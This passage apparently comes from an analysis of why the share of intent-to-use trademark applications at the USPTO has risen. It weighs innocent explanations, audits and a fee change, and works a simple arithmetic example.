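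The rise has several possible innocent explanations. Businesses often want to secure a name before they pay for packaging, and AI tools may help small firms apply earlier. Applicants whose specimens fail can switch to this basis, so stricter examination of photographs would increase its share, even among people who really sell their goods.

The share of intent-to-use applications could also rise without any increase in their number. If 40,000 of 100,000 applications were intent-to-use and better controls then stopped 10,000 false use-based ones, the share would rise from 40% to 44%. In that case, the trend would be a sign that the controls were working.

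The timing does not establish a cause, because the two years began at about the time the USPTO started directed audits, in October 2024, and also included the fee change of January 2025. The USPTO could learn more by counting the applications themselves, by account, and tracking how many reach proof of use. If the filings were speculative, a smaller share should reach that stage than in earlier groups, although honest new businesses also fail. Most applicants who filed in late 2024 can wait until about the end of 2028 to prove use.
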